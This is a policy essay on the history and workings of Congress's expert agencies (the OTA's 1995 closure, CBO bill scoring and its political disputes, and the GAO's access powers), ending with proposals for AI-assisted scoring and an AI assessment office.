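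Once the board had agreed to a study, a team from several disciplines carried it out. The OTA brought in contractors early to help define the question. It also convened an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). Outside specialists reviewed the work before the OTA published it. The final report set out policy options and their likely effects but did not choose between the options. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this in 2006 with the National Academies, whose experts generally try to agree on what Congress should do. He said members often do not want to be told what to do and would rather see the pros and cons of each option.

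The OTA relied on many outside experts for this work. In his farewell tribute to the agency, *In Memoriam* (1995), Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who served on its board, counted several hundred panelists and workshop participants in a typical year and as many as 1,500 in some years. Representative Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, told the House that the OTA used more than 5,000 outside specialists a year, including reviewers. A 1975 study of offshore energy involved nearly 15,000 people.

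Even so, some critics thought the process left out the public. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that the OTA never developed a way to include the informed views of laypeople. He also thought the OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because deciding which effects to study and how to weigh them involves value judgments. One former OTA employee called the complaint about public participation "outrageous". Another conceded that the process could take a long time and still leave some groups dissatisfied.

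Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, gave the House an example of a study in progress. In 1994 Congress was working on a bill to help the FBI carry out lawful wiretaps on new telephone technology. The FBI and the telephone companies disagreed widely about the cost, and members and their staff did not have time to learn enough about the technology to judge who was right. In September Oxley asked the OTA to work out the cost to the industry. Republicans were then in the minority in the House, so the request would have needed the support of a committee chair, the board or the director. Oxley found that the OTA had already completed many telecommunications studies and had knowledgeable staff who could start quickly. By June 21, 1995, according to the Congressional Record (1995), he had the preliminary results and expected the final report in July. Congress had passed the wiretap act in the meantime,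 so the study could only help with carrying out the law.

Other studies affected decisions more directly, according to the office's defenders. Representative James Walsh, a New York Republican, said an OTA review of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers had helped save $368 million. He also cited OTA work that supported mammograms for older people and found that cholesterol screening for them would be far too expensive. Walsh made these claims during a fight over the office's survival, and nobody can say what Congress would have done without the reports.

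The OTA received $2 million for fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million for fiscal 1995. Adjusted for inflation, its budget peaked in fiscal 1992 and was about 5% lower by 1995. From fiscal 1985 on, the law limited it to 143 staff employees. Budget documents for fiscal 1993 list 210 people, possibly because the count had started to include contractors. The office began about 20 projects a year, which works out to very roughly $1 million each. It published nearly 750 works, but many were background papers, memoranda, case studies or workshop proceedings rather than full assessments.

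A full assessment could take 18 months or more. Since each Congress lasts two years, a committee chair who ordered one in the first few months might receive it with little time left to legislate. The OTA tried to make up for this with briefings, interim papers and testimony. At its busiest, its staff testified to committees more than once a week.

### The troubled 1970s and the missile defense dispute

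By 1977 the OTA's first director, Daddario, had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and the appropriations committees had cut the agency's budget. A New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, of taking over the agency. According to the Federation of American Scientists, board members even had their own aides working inside the office. The board was split evenly so that neither party could outvote the other, but individual members still treated the OTA as an extension of their own staff.

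The quality of the OTA's work was also in dispute. In 1978 a House science subcommittee concluded that the office did an essential job that no other congressional agency could duplicate. A year later Senator Jim Sasser, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that funded the OTA, passed on complaints from colleagues that its studies were mediocre, repeated work done elsewhere and ended up unused in a warehouse. His subcommittee also asked about contracts that had run late or over budget. The OTA replied that most overruns occurred because it had changed a study's scope after work began. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in his 1980 book *Fat City* that the OTA concentrated on Kennedy's concerns and always reached Kennedy's conclusions.

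By the time *Fat City* came out, the board had stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing the advisory panels. John Gibbons took over as director in 1979 and worked to keep the office out of partisan disputes. These changes put some distance between the politicians who approved the studies and the staff who wrote them, and the OTA's reputation slowly recovered. In 1988 the Associated Press called it a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

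The OTA's independence faced its hardest test in 1984. The year before, President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter cast doubt on the plan in an OTA paper, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it. Experts from the missile defense program and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons had three outside analysts review it. They praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, so the OTA let it stand.

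That same year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*. It described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defense and said that Carter's paper had disclosed highly sensitive information. It also accused at least one OTA division of putting discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis. If Heritage was right about the reviewers, their approval counts for less. But Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said in 2016 that the technology plainly would not work as claimed and that the OTA had simply said so.

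The Heritage critique was less hostile than its later reputation suggests. Heritage said the OTA performed an important function and that its quality controls seemed as careful as those of the GAO and the CBO. Its main concern was papers that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, and it wanted Congress to examine the office's procedures. Congress raised the OTA's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the fiscal year that began that October, so the dispute does not seem to have harmed the office much at the time. But it did leave some lasting enemies. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called the office's missile defense work "both pernicious and distorted".

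### The votes of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994, and their leaders soon announced that they would eliminate the OTA. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the CRS could probably take over many of the OTA's duties. The House did not formally appoint members to the OTA's board in the new Congress, which left the Senate members to run it alone. In June 1995 the House Appropriations Committee approved a legislative branch funding bill that included no money for the OTA.

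The House rejected a transfer of the OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) on June 21, then adopted it on June 22. The CRS's history of the OTA seems to contradict itself on this point, because it says in one place that the transfer amendment did not pass and in another quotes a Senate report that says the House voted for the transfer.

| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
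| June 21 | House votes on replacing Fazio's amendment, which would keep the OTA, with Houghton's transfer to the CRS | Adopted, 228–201 |
| June 21 | House votes on adding the transfer to the bill | Rejected, 213–214 |
| June 22 | House votes again on adding the transfer | Adopted, 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate votes on setting aside an amendment to give the OTA $15 million | Set aside, 54–45 |
| July 27 | Negotiators from both chambers settle the final bill | OTA to close |

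Fazio proposed $18.6 million to keep the OTA as it was. Houghton offered a cheaper substitute that would give the CRS $15 million to carry on the OTA's work and take about $16.6 million from the rest of the Library of Congress. The House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's, but then narrowly voted against adding it to the bill. Democrats protested that the presiding officer had closed the vote while two of their members stood in front of him holding their voting cards.

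The next day the Republican majority leader, Dick Armey, defended the ruling, saying in the Congressional Record that a Republican who would have voted no arrived seconds after the two Democrats. With all three votes, the amendment would have failed in a 215 to 215 tie. But Armey acknowledged that many members felt cheated, particularly Republicans who had backed Houghton, and asked the House to cancel the result and vote again. According to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), about 30 Republicans then joined nearly all the Democrats to pass the transfer, even though Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill, had just told them that Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed it.

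The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the House plan, saying a merger would badly harm the CRS. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed an amendment to give the OTA $15 million while the Librarian of Congress drew up a plan to combine it with the GAO and the Government Printing Office. The Senate tabled the amendment, which killed it without a direct vote. Both parties were divided. The amendment's sponsors included the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, according to the American Institute of Physics news bulletin, while the Democrat Harry Reid joined the motion to table it.

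A conference committee, in which members of both chambers write the final version of a bill, usually looks for a compromise, and this one could have chosen a figure between the House's $15 million and the Senate's zero. But Packard, who managed the bill for the House, opposed the House's own position. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) had already warned that he intended to fight in conference to shut the office down. Senator Connie Mack, who managed the bill for the Senate, also wanted to abolish the OTA. By the end of July the conferees had agreed to close it, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, and they were unlikely to reject funding for all of Congress to save one small agency.

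The conference report set aside $6.1 million for severance pay and other closing costs, but according to the CRS history, the OTA received $3.6 million. The office closed on September 29, 1995, with more than 30 reports still undelivered to the committees that had requested them.

### Why Congress closed the OTA but only trimmed larger agencies

The new majority wanted to shrink the government and to be seen starting with Congress. The House bill cut about $155 million, or 8.2%, from the legislative branch. It eliminated 2,350 jobs, reflected a one-third cut in House committee staff and ended funding for the House barbershop and beauty shop. Senate leaders wanted to save $200 million. Packard told members that the vote on the OTA would show whether they were serious about downsizing. The desire for visible cuts explains the timing of the OTA's closure and why leaders might prefer closing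 a whole agency to another round of small cuts.

Congress did not need to close the OTA to achieve the savings it wanted. Fazio pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, which was more than the OTA's entire budget. Moving the office out of rented space would have saved another $2 million a year. Cuts also had some Democratic support. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, praised the House bill to constituents in *Congressional Reform* (1995), listing the OTA among the agencies it would downsize. If Congress had only wanted a smaller OTA, it could have accepted Houghton's plan, which cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and about a third of its budget.

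Packard's main argument was that the OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. The CRS had a science division and the GAO had some scientific staff, so Packard thought they could do the same work. Opponents had made this objection before the office existed, and Sasser had repeated it in 1979. The agencies did cover many of the same subjects, but their methods differed. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, described the GAO as an organization of auditors and accountants and the CRS as busy with members' requests, and added that both were likely to face budget cuts or extra duties themselves. The Senate committee that wanted to close the OTA also said that its purposes, procedures and methods were "quite different" from those of the CRS. The two committees therefore agreed to close the office for conflicting reasons. The House committee thought the CRS could take over any work worth keeping,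 while the Senate committee thought that taking on this work would damage the CRS.

Slowness was a more serious fault. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House science committee when the OTA closed, said in 2001 that the office's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Packard complained in 1995 about late reports and about the OTA's refusal to study the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress abandoned after spending billions of dollars. The second complaint hardly suggests that the office was useless, since Packard's point was that a study might have helped. The panels and outside reviews that made the reports trustworthy caused most of the delays, which would therefore have been hard to eliminate. Congress could have asked for shorter studies, though some early critics had complained that the OTA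 produced too many of them. The House committee recommended university research as a substitute, but Peha observed that it rarely appears when Congress needs it most.

Suspicions of bias ran deepest among conservatives. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis called the belief that the OTA was biased the main reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. That belief probably made it easier for many Republicans to vote for closure in 1995. But in the House debate on the two amendments, Packard, the only speaker who opposed keeping the office's work, did not accuse it of bias and instead praised its "invaluable service" and its "good, solid professionals". Five of the nine members who spoke for keeping that work were Republicans. Packard may have thought that praise would win more votes than an attack, so the speeches don't show why nearly 200 Republicans voted no. They do suggest that leaders felt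 able to close the office without arguing that its work was unsound.

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that the OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only if its users see it as credible, legitimate and salient (relevant to what they have to decide). In Goldman's view, the OTA eventually became credible and legitimate but never salient.

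The rules on requests support Goldman's argument. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start studies, and House Republicans had not chaired a committee in 40 years. Dozens of them were also new to Congress in 1995. Several Republicans who defended the office, including Houghton, Oxley and William Clinger, who chaired the House oversight committee, knew it well from serving on its board or leading committees that used it. The House had also cut its committee staff, who read the reports for members, by a third.

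Lack of demand cannot fully explain the closure. Houghton reports that the OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, and a majority of the House voted to preserve its work. But members could value the office's advice without needing it for their immediate work, and for most supporters, losing it would not have mattered enough to justify a fight with their leaders.

The OTA's small size also made it easier to close, because Congress could remove it completely without stopping any other work. Closing it saved little, since its $22 million budget was less than 1% of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch. The House bill's cut to the GAO was worth about three times as much, but even a deep cut there would still leave Congress with an auditor.

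After the final House vote on the OTA, the next amendment offered the CBO another $1.1 million. Congress had recently passed a law against imposing unfunded costs on state and local governments, and members could invoke it against a bill only if the CBO estimated that the costs would exceed a set threshold. Clinger, who had also spoken up for the OTA, warned that the law would lose its credibility without accurate estimates. Even Fazio, who opposed taking the money from a folklife center, agreed that the CBO needed more. Nobody could make that argument for the OTA, because Congress did not need its findings to act on a bill. The 1972 act described them as one factor that Congress might consider "whenever appropriate".

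The OTA had powerful defenders, including Clinger and Henry Hyde, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, as well as senior senators from both parties. But it had no ally among the people who controlled its funding. Gingrich, Packard and Mack all opposed it, and they could defund it through a single spending bill without persuading Congress to repeal the 1972 act. A majority of the House supported the office, but that was not enough to protect it once the decision moved to a small group of negotiators.

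The desire for visible cuts probably explains why Congress closed the OTA in 1995. Congress chose the OTA largely because it could keep passing laws and budgets without the office. Complaints about the OTA's speed and fairness made that choice easier to defend, but by most accounts the office was better run in 1995 than in 1977, when it survived.

### What replaced the OTA in the first years

The House Appropriations Committee had suggested that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the GAO, the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions could meet Congress's remaining needs. No single one of them inherited the OTA's staff, budget and duties. Coates's *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* raised the possibility of doing the work outside government. Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but its use of them soon fell back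 to the earlier level, according to an analysis cited by the CRS. Ban and colleagues found that committees that had relied most on Congress's own information began to invite far fewer technical witnesses. Members could still read the OTA's old reports, which the government issued on CD-ROM in 1996, but these did not cover later developments.

The GAO opened a small technology and engineering center in 2000. The following year, negotiators on the legislative branch spending bill told the GAO to spend up to $500,000 of its budget on a trial technology assessment. That limit was about 2% of what the OTA had received in fiscal 1995. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies, and six House members wrote in support of the trial. After talking to congressional staff, the GAO chose to study biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. It followed its usual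 audit procedures and worked with the National Academies to hold two meetings, where 35 outside experts advised on the technology and its effects on privacy and civil liberties. Congress had asked for the results by June 15, 2002, and the GAO published its report that November.

Congress continued the experiment through instructions in its spending reports and did not give the GAO a statutory duty to conduct technology assessments. The GAO completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the projects the OTA used to start in a single year.

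## The Congressional Budget Office: why Congress kept using it

Congress could pass any law without an OTA report, but it has much more trouble legislating without the CBO. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and other budget rules give members reasons to care about the estimates. The office has angered leaders of both parties since it opened in 1975, but they have kept asking it for estimates.

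### How a bill gets its score

The CBO's work on a bill usually starts before the bill is public. Committee staff ask for the rough cost of several versions of an idea, and the office answers thousands of such requests a year. The CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the office keeps these early estimates and the name of the committee confidential until the proposal becomes public. Members can therefore drop an expensive idea without embarrassment. The CBO produces a formal estimate after a full committee approves the bill, though committees and party leaders can ask for one at other stages.

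The CBO scores a bill by estimating how it would change spending and revenue relative to a baseline, which is a ten-year projection under current law. Congress wrote some of the baseline's assumptions into a 1985 law, and some of them depart from current law. According to the CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the agency must assume that most spending programs costing more than $50 million a year will continue after they expire. That assumption added $1.1 trillion for food stamps alone to the ten-year baseline the CBO published in January 2025. The agency must make the same assumption about expiring taxes only if they feed trust funds, as the fuel taxes that pay for highways do. A bill that extends food stamps unchanged is therefore scored as costing nothing, while a bill that extends an expiring income tax cut is scored at the full revenue loss.

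The analysts also predict how people will respond, for example how many will claim a new benefit. They normally hold the size of the economy fixed, unless Congress asks for a "dynamic" analysis that lets it change. Another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation, supplies the estimates for changes to income and payroll taxes. The analysts must often predict what the executive branch will do as well. A 2022 law required the health department to negotiate some drug prices for Medicare but left much of the design to the department, so the CBO had to guess how it would select the drugs. If an agency has formally proposed a rule but not finished it, the baseline usually includes half of the rule's expected effect.

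In a simple case from 2026, two Senate committees drafted a bill to provide $72 billion, which agencies could commit to spend at any time through 2029. The CBO estimated that the bill would add $72 billion to deficits over a decade, or about $94 billion with interest, according to *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits.

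The CBO sends its estimate to the sponsor and to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and soon afterwards posts it online with an explanation. It describes its estimates as advisory and leaves the budget committees to enforce the budget rules. If a bill appears to break a rule, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that stops the bill unless the chamber waives the rule. In the Senate, a waiver usually takes 60 votes.

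These rules matter most in reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, as the Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with Congressional Cost Estimates* (2026) explains. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill may not include provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into such a bill. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, told reporters that the ban sounded like a policy change and would probably not survive, according to Fortune (2025). Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal broadband money to give it a budget effect. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the new version, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

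Congress can also ignore its own rules. A 2010 law orders automatic spending cuts if new laws add to the deficit, but the White House budget office enforces it, generally using its own estimates. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, complained to the CBO that Congress frequently exempts bills or erases the recorded deficit increases before any cuts happen.

### The founding choices of 1974 and 1975

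The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, jointly appoint the CBO's director to a renewable four-year term after hearing from the two budget committees. The law requires them to disregard party. Either chamber can remove a director by passing a resolution, though neither has done so. These rules give the director little formal protection, since a party that controls only one chamber could dismiss the director, and the office has no bipartisan board to prevent it.

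The first director, the economist Alice Rivlin, took office in February 1975 after the two chambers had argued for months about whom to appoint. The House wanted a small staff to supply budget figures, while the Senate wanted an office that could also analyze policy. Rivlin built the office the Senate wanted. She hired people for their professional skills instead of their party connections, refused to recommend policies and made the office's reports public. These practices lasted, and the CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990) lists "No Policy Recommendations" and "Full Disclosure" first under its institutional culture.

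The CBO still hires without regard to party and limits its employees' political activity and financial interests. To keep members from suppressing unwelcome findings, its rules also require it to publish a report if the member who requested it withdraws the request when the work is nearly complete.

### Estimates that angered the party in power

Rivlin's choices faced an early test in 1977, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. President Jimmy Carter proposed a large energy plan, and the CBO concluded that it would save less energy than the administration claimed. Democratic leaders were unhappy that an office they had created was helping the plan's critics, but Rivlin stayed on as director until 1983.

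The office did more damage to President Bill Clinton's health plan. In February 1994 it estimated that the plan would add $74 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the administration had promised to reduce them by nearly $60 billion. It also concluded that the premiums employers would have to pay belonged in the federal budget, which made it easier for opponents to call them taxes. A Democratic Congress had appointed the office's director, Robert Reischauer. Neither chamber voted on the plan. It had other problems, including opposition from insurers and small businesses, so we cannot say how much the estimate contributed to its failure.

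In March 2017 the CBO, under a director whom Republicans had chosen, estimated that a Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The House amended the bill and passed it in May without waiting for a new estimate. That July Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, offered an amendment to a spending bill that would have abolished the CBO's Budget Analysis Division, whose 89 employees produced most of its estimates for bills. Mark Meadows, who led the conservative House Freedom Caucus, wanted the office to combine estimates from think tanks instead. The House rejected Griffith's amendment by 309 votes to 116, and about half of the Republicans who voted opposed it. Like the leaders who closed the OTA, Griffith tried to use a spending bill to remove experts without repealing the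 law that created their agency, but this time many members of the majority party still wanted the work done.

The attacks resumed in 2025, when Republicans were preparing a large tax and spending bill. Before the CBO published its estimate of the bill, the White House press secretary called the office "historically wrong" and Senator John Thune, the Republican leader, called it "flat wrong" about the 2017 tax cuts (Fortune, 2025). After Congress passed the bill, the CBO estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years and leave 10 million more people without health insurance.

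Senate Republicans had meanwhile found that changing the baseline worked better than attacking the CBO's estimate. They measured the bill against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the expiring tax cuts would continue. On that basis, the bill would increase the deficit by only $366 billion, according to a separate CBO analysis they requested, which is summarized in AllMind AI's *GOP megabill's final score*. There is a fair argument for their approach, because the ordinary baseline already assumes that many spending programs will continue. But as Arnold Ventures' *Reflecting Reality in Budget Baselines* had warned, the change could hide much of a bill's effect on the budget. The CBO did the arithmetic honestly in both cases, but its independence did not give it the power to choose which baseline the Senate would use.

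The House Budget Committee held an oversight hearing on the CBO that November, and eight Republican members sent written questions afterwards. Several asked about technical matters, such as how far the baseline departs from current law, and one asked the office to prioritize scoring a bill on how Medicare pays for certain drugs.

### How accurate the estimates are

The CBO's critics in 2025 had some evidence. The office itself had reported that federal receipts after the 2017 tax cuts were $1.5 trillion, or 5.6%, above its forecast. It attributed much of the gap to inflation during the pandemic, which no forecaster could reasonably have predicted in 2018. That part of the error is weak evidence that the office misjudged the tax cuts themselves.

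Some other misses are harder to excuse. In 2010 the CBO expected about 21 million people to have insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, roughly twice as many as did. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, a critical report by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open government, also discusses the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. That act's clean energy tax credits later looked far more expensive than in the first estimates. The Joint Committee on Taxation made those estimates, and the CBO is legally required to use them.

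The office aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its forecasts should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Its regular published reviews of its own record have generally found its economic forecasts about as accurate as those of the administration and private forecasters. Its forecasts of budget totals can be close even in a chaotic year. In February 2026 it forecast a deficit of $1.9 trillion for the fiscal year. The Supreme Court then struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, eliminating about $250 billion in expected revenue, and the CBO raised its estimate to $2.1 trillion, according to CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026). The Treasury's final figure was nearly $2 trillion, as reported in The Fiscal Times' *Budget* (2026). The February forecast was close partly because other taxes brought in more than expected, which helped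 offset the lost tariff revenue.

A forecast of the whole budget is also easier to check than the score of a single bill. Once a bill becomes law, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and if Congress changes or drops the bill, the original estimate can't be tested.

### Executive data, closed models and the queue

Although the CBO can disagree with the executive, it depends on the executive for data, including federal statistics, program records and the material agencies submit with the president's budget. Some of this material has become less informative. Capretta (2026), in *The Office of Management and Budget’s Minimalist Mid-Session Review*, complained that the White House's summer forecast gave Congress little useful information about the condition of the Treasury. Poor executive forecasts make the CBO's independent forecasts more valuable to Congress, but they also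 give its analysts less information to work with.

Outsiders can check only part of the CBO's work. The office publishes the code for a growing number of models, but only "when practicable", and for some analyses it releases only segments of the code. Some of its models use confidential records that it is not allowed to share. A member of Congress who doubts an estimate from one of those models can read about the method and question the analysts but cannot rerun the calculation.

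Time is a more immediate limit. The CBO (2026) published 779 cost estimates in 2025, fewer than its usual total of about 1,000. It has since sped up, but its backlog of estimates has grown. The table's figures for the last two quarters come from Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026), which took them from the office's reports, and the earlier figures come directly from the CBO (2026).

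| Quarter | Estimates published | Estimates still in preparation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 166 | 270 |
| January–March 2026 | 263 | 282 |
| April–June 2026 | 248 | 353 |
| July–September 2026 | 314 | 395 |

In the first nine months of 2026 the office published 825 estimates, more than in all of 2025. The Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act was on the waiting list at the end of all four quarters, but the SECURE Grid Act got its estimate 13 days after a committee approved it. Congress sets the office's priorities, so a bill may wait for months because no leader plans to bring it to a vote. The published lists do not give the age of each request, so it is hard to tell how many delays hold up anything important.

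Staffing probably explains part of the queue. The CBO asked for enough money in fiscal 2026 to grow from about 270 employees to 285, according to its *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*. In January 2026 it still had about 270.

Quick estimates can be incomplete. In November 2026, with a Senate vote expected within days, the CBO told two senators that a major construction permitting bill would add less than $1 billion to the deficit over ten years. Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Permitting Bill Costs Under $1 Billion* (2026) points out that this preliminary figure left out possible payments from the Judgment Fund, which covers court awards against the government, and did not include a full dynamic analysis. Even so, the senators had an estimate before they voted, whereas the OTA often could not finish its work in time.

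### Rival scores made with AI

Outside groups such as the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model have published their own estimates of major bills for years. AI could make such estimates much cheaper to produce. A November 2026 Washington Post opinion article, listed on RealClearPolitics as *AI Breaks Another Washington Monopoly* (2026), argued that the CBO will face more competition than ever and that this will be good for both Congress and the CBO.

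An AI agent can read a thousand-page bill, pick out the provisions that affect spending and run whatever code the CBO has released. The office posted 16 new sets of code in the first quarter of 2026, including its models for tariffs and construction permits. Outsiders could use an agent to produce rough figures for bills still waiting for a CBO estimate, find mistakes before a vote, or show how much a score depends on one doubtful assumption. Minority members, who rarely get priority for their requests, might benefit most.

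But scoring a bill often involves harder work than running the code. An analyst scoring a health bill has to judge how insurers, patients and a federal department will behave under rules that do not exist yet, and may need confidential records to do it. AI does not give outsiders those records. Rivals may also choose their own baselines, while the CBO notes that its baseline gives all its estimates a common set of assumptions, so members can compare one bill with another.

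Interested parties would use the same tools. In May 2025, while Congress was considering the ban on state AI rules, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) that differing state rules would jeopardize the growth and budget relief that AI could bring. With cheap AI, a lobby could run hundreds of versions of such an analysis and publish the one it liked best. Committees would again be relying on interested advisers, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but there would be many of them, each with figures to support its advice.

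Rival scores seem most useful as a check on the CBO, provided their makers publish the code and assumptions. They are a poor replacement for it, because ruling on a point of order requires a single estimate and someone has to choose it. The budget committees already have that power, and the 2025 dispute over baselines suggests that a chair with 20 credible-looking scores would be tempted to use it.

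### An AI counterpart to the score

The CBO has studied AI mainly as a budget question. Its first report on AI, which the House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned, discussed qualitatively how AI could affect the economy and the government's finances. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square that he saw no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect federal taxes and spending.

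Congress could use a procedure like the CBO's for AI policy. A law could require a published assessment of any bill that would authorize or pay for a major government AI system. The assessment might report what the system would do, how it performed in tests, how often it made mistakes and whether anyone outside the agency could check it. A member could raise a point of order against a bill that lacked one. Committees would then need the office that wrote the assessments, as they need the CBO, whether or not they liked its work.

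The number itself is much harder to copy. Budget effects all come in dollars, so the CBO can subtract a saving from a cost, but nobody knows how to subtract quicker benefit payments from a small chance that a model helps someone attack the power grid. Setting a baseline is also difficult, because an AI assessor would have to project what models will be able to do, which can change greatly within months, whereas budget analysts project the effects of current law.

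An office that assesses rare disasters also gets almost no feedback on its estimates. CBO's deficit forecasts can be checked every October, when the Treasury reports the actual deficit. But suppose an office estimates that some AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of five years without one is about 95% if the estimate is right, and about 77% if the true annual chance is 5%. Congress would therefore learn very little from five quiet years about whether to trust the office, and a party that disliked the estimate could go on calling it alarmist.

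An AI office could measure some things directly, such as how often a benefits system wrongly rejects a claim, what each decision costs and how many rejections are overturned on appeal. Budget scoring also relies on conventions, some of which come from a presidential commission that reported in 1967, seven years before Congress created the CBO. AI testing may develop its own conventions. Until it does, an AI office would do better to publish several measured results with their uncertainties than to combine them into a single risk score. A single score would require weights, which the parties would dispute as well, since in 2025 they could not agree even on a baseline for budget estimates.

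## The Government Accountability Office: powers of access and attacks on its independence

The GAO mostly examines what agencies have already done, whereas most OTA and CBO studies are about what might happen if Congress passed a law. The GAO needs agencies' records for this work, and it can sue to get them. Congress created it in 1921 to audit federal spending, and it now has about 3,000 employees. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent but cannot dismiss the appointee. Congress can do so by impeachment, or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty, though the president can veto the resolution.

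### From a request to a lawsuit

Most GAO studies are required by law or requested by a congressional committee. GAO staff ask the agency under review for documents and interviews, and agencies usually cooperate. If an agency does not provide records within a reasonable time, a 1980 law gives the Comptroller General a formal procedure for seeking them.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Demand letter | The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, giving the legal authority and the reason for the request. The agency head has 20 days to reply and must explain any refusal. |
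| Report | If the GAO still has not seen the records, the Comptroller General can report this to the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress. |
| Waiting period | The president or the budget director has 20 days to block a lawsuit by certifying that disclosure would do serious harm. |
| Lawsuit | The Comptroller General can ask the federal district court in Washington to order the agency head to produce the records. |

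The certificate can block a suit only over records of internal deliberations or law enforcement records, and only if releasing them could be expected to substantially impair government operations. The president or the budget director must sign it personally. The Comptroller General also cannot sue for records that another statute requires the agency to withhold, or for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

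If a benefits agency used AI to decide claims, the GAO could therefore demand the test results, the error logs and the contract. It would have a much weaker claim to the National Security Agency's classified tests of frontier models, because the president might be able to block a lawsuit to obtain them. The procedure also covers only what agencies hold, so it mostly excludes a company's own files on its models.

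### Why the GAO cannot enforce its findings

The Supreme Court set the outer limit of the GAO's powers in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The year before, Congress had passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set falling limits on the deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was projected to exceed them. The CBO and the White House budget office would each estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts, program by program. The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, would review their work and report his own figures to the president, who had to order exactly those cuts.

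Representative Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat, and 11 other members of Congress challenged the act. So did a union of federal employees, some of whose members had lost a cost-of-living increase. They argued that Congress had given an executive job to an officer whom it could remove.

The Court agreed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for five justices that deciding which cuts the act required meant executing the law. He reasoned that the Constitution leaves this task to the executive, and that Congress cannot keep control of the task by giving it to an officer Congress can remove. Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, but Burger thought the officer would still have reason to fear its power to do so.

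Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Thurgood Marshall, reached the same result for a different reason. He thought the Comptroller General's duties, most of which involve helping Congress, were a better guide to whom the officer served than the removal power was. Congress can make policy that binds the nation only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, so he reasoned that it could not let its own agent make such policy. Justice Byron White dissented. He pointed out that removal by joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which gave Congress little real control over the office. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the old removal provision and left the new budget act in force.

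Congress had included a fallback in the act in case the courts struck down the GAO's role. Both chambers voted to confirm the first round of cuts, worth $11.7 billion, and in 1987 Congress gave the final calculation of cuts to the White House budget office. The GAO went back to reviewing and reporting. It kept its audits and legal opinions because they do not bind the executive branch. The same limit would apply to an AI office inside Congress. It could inspect an agency's system and publish what it found, but Congress could not give it the power to switch the system off.

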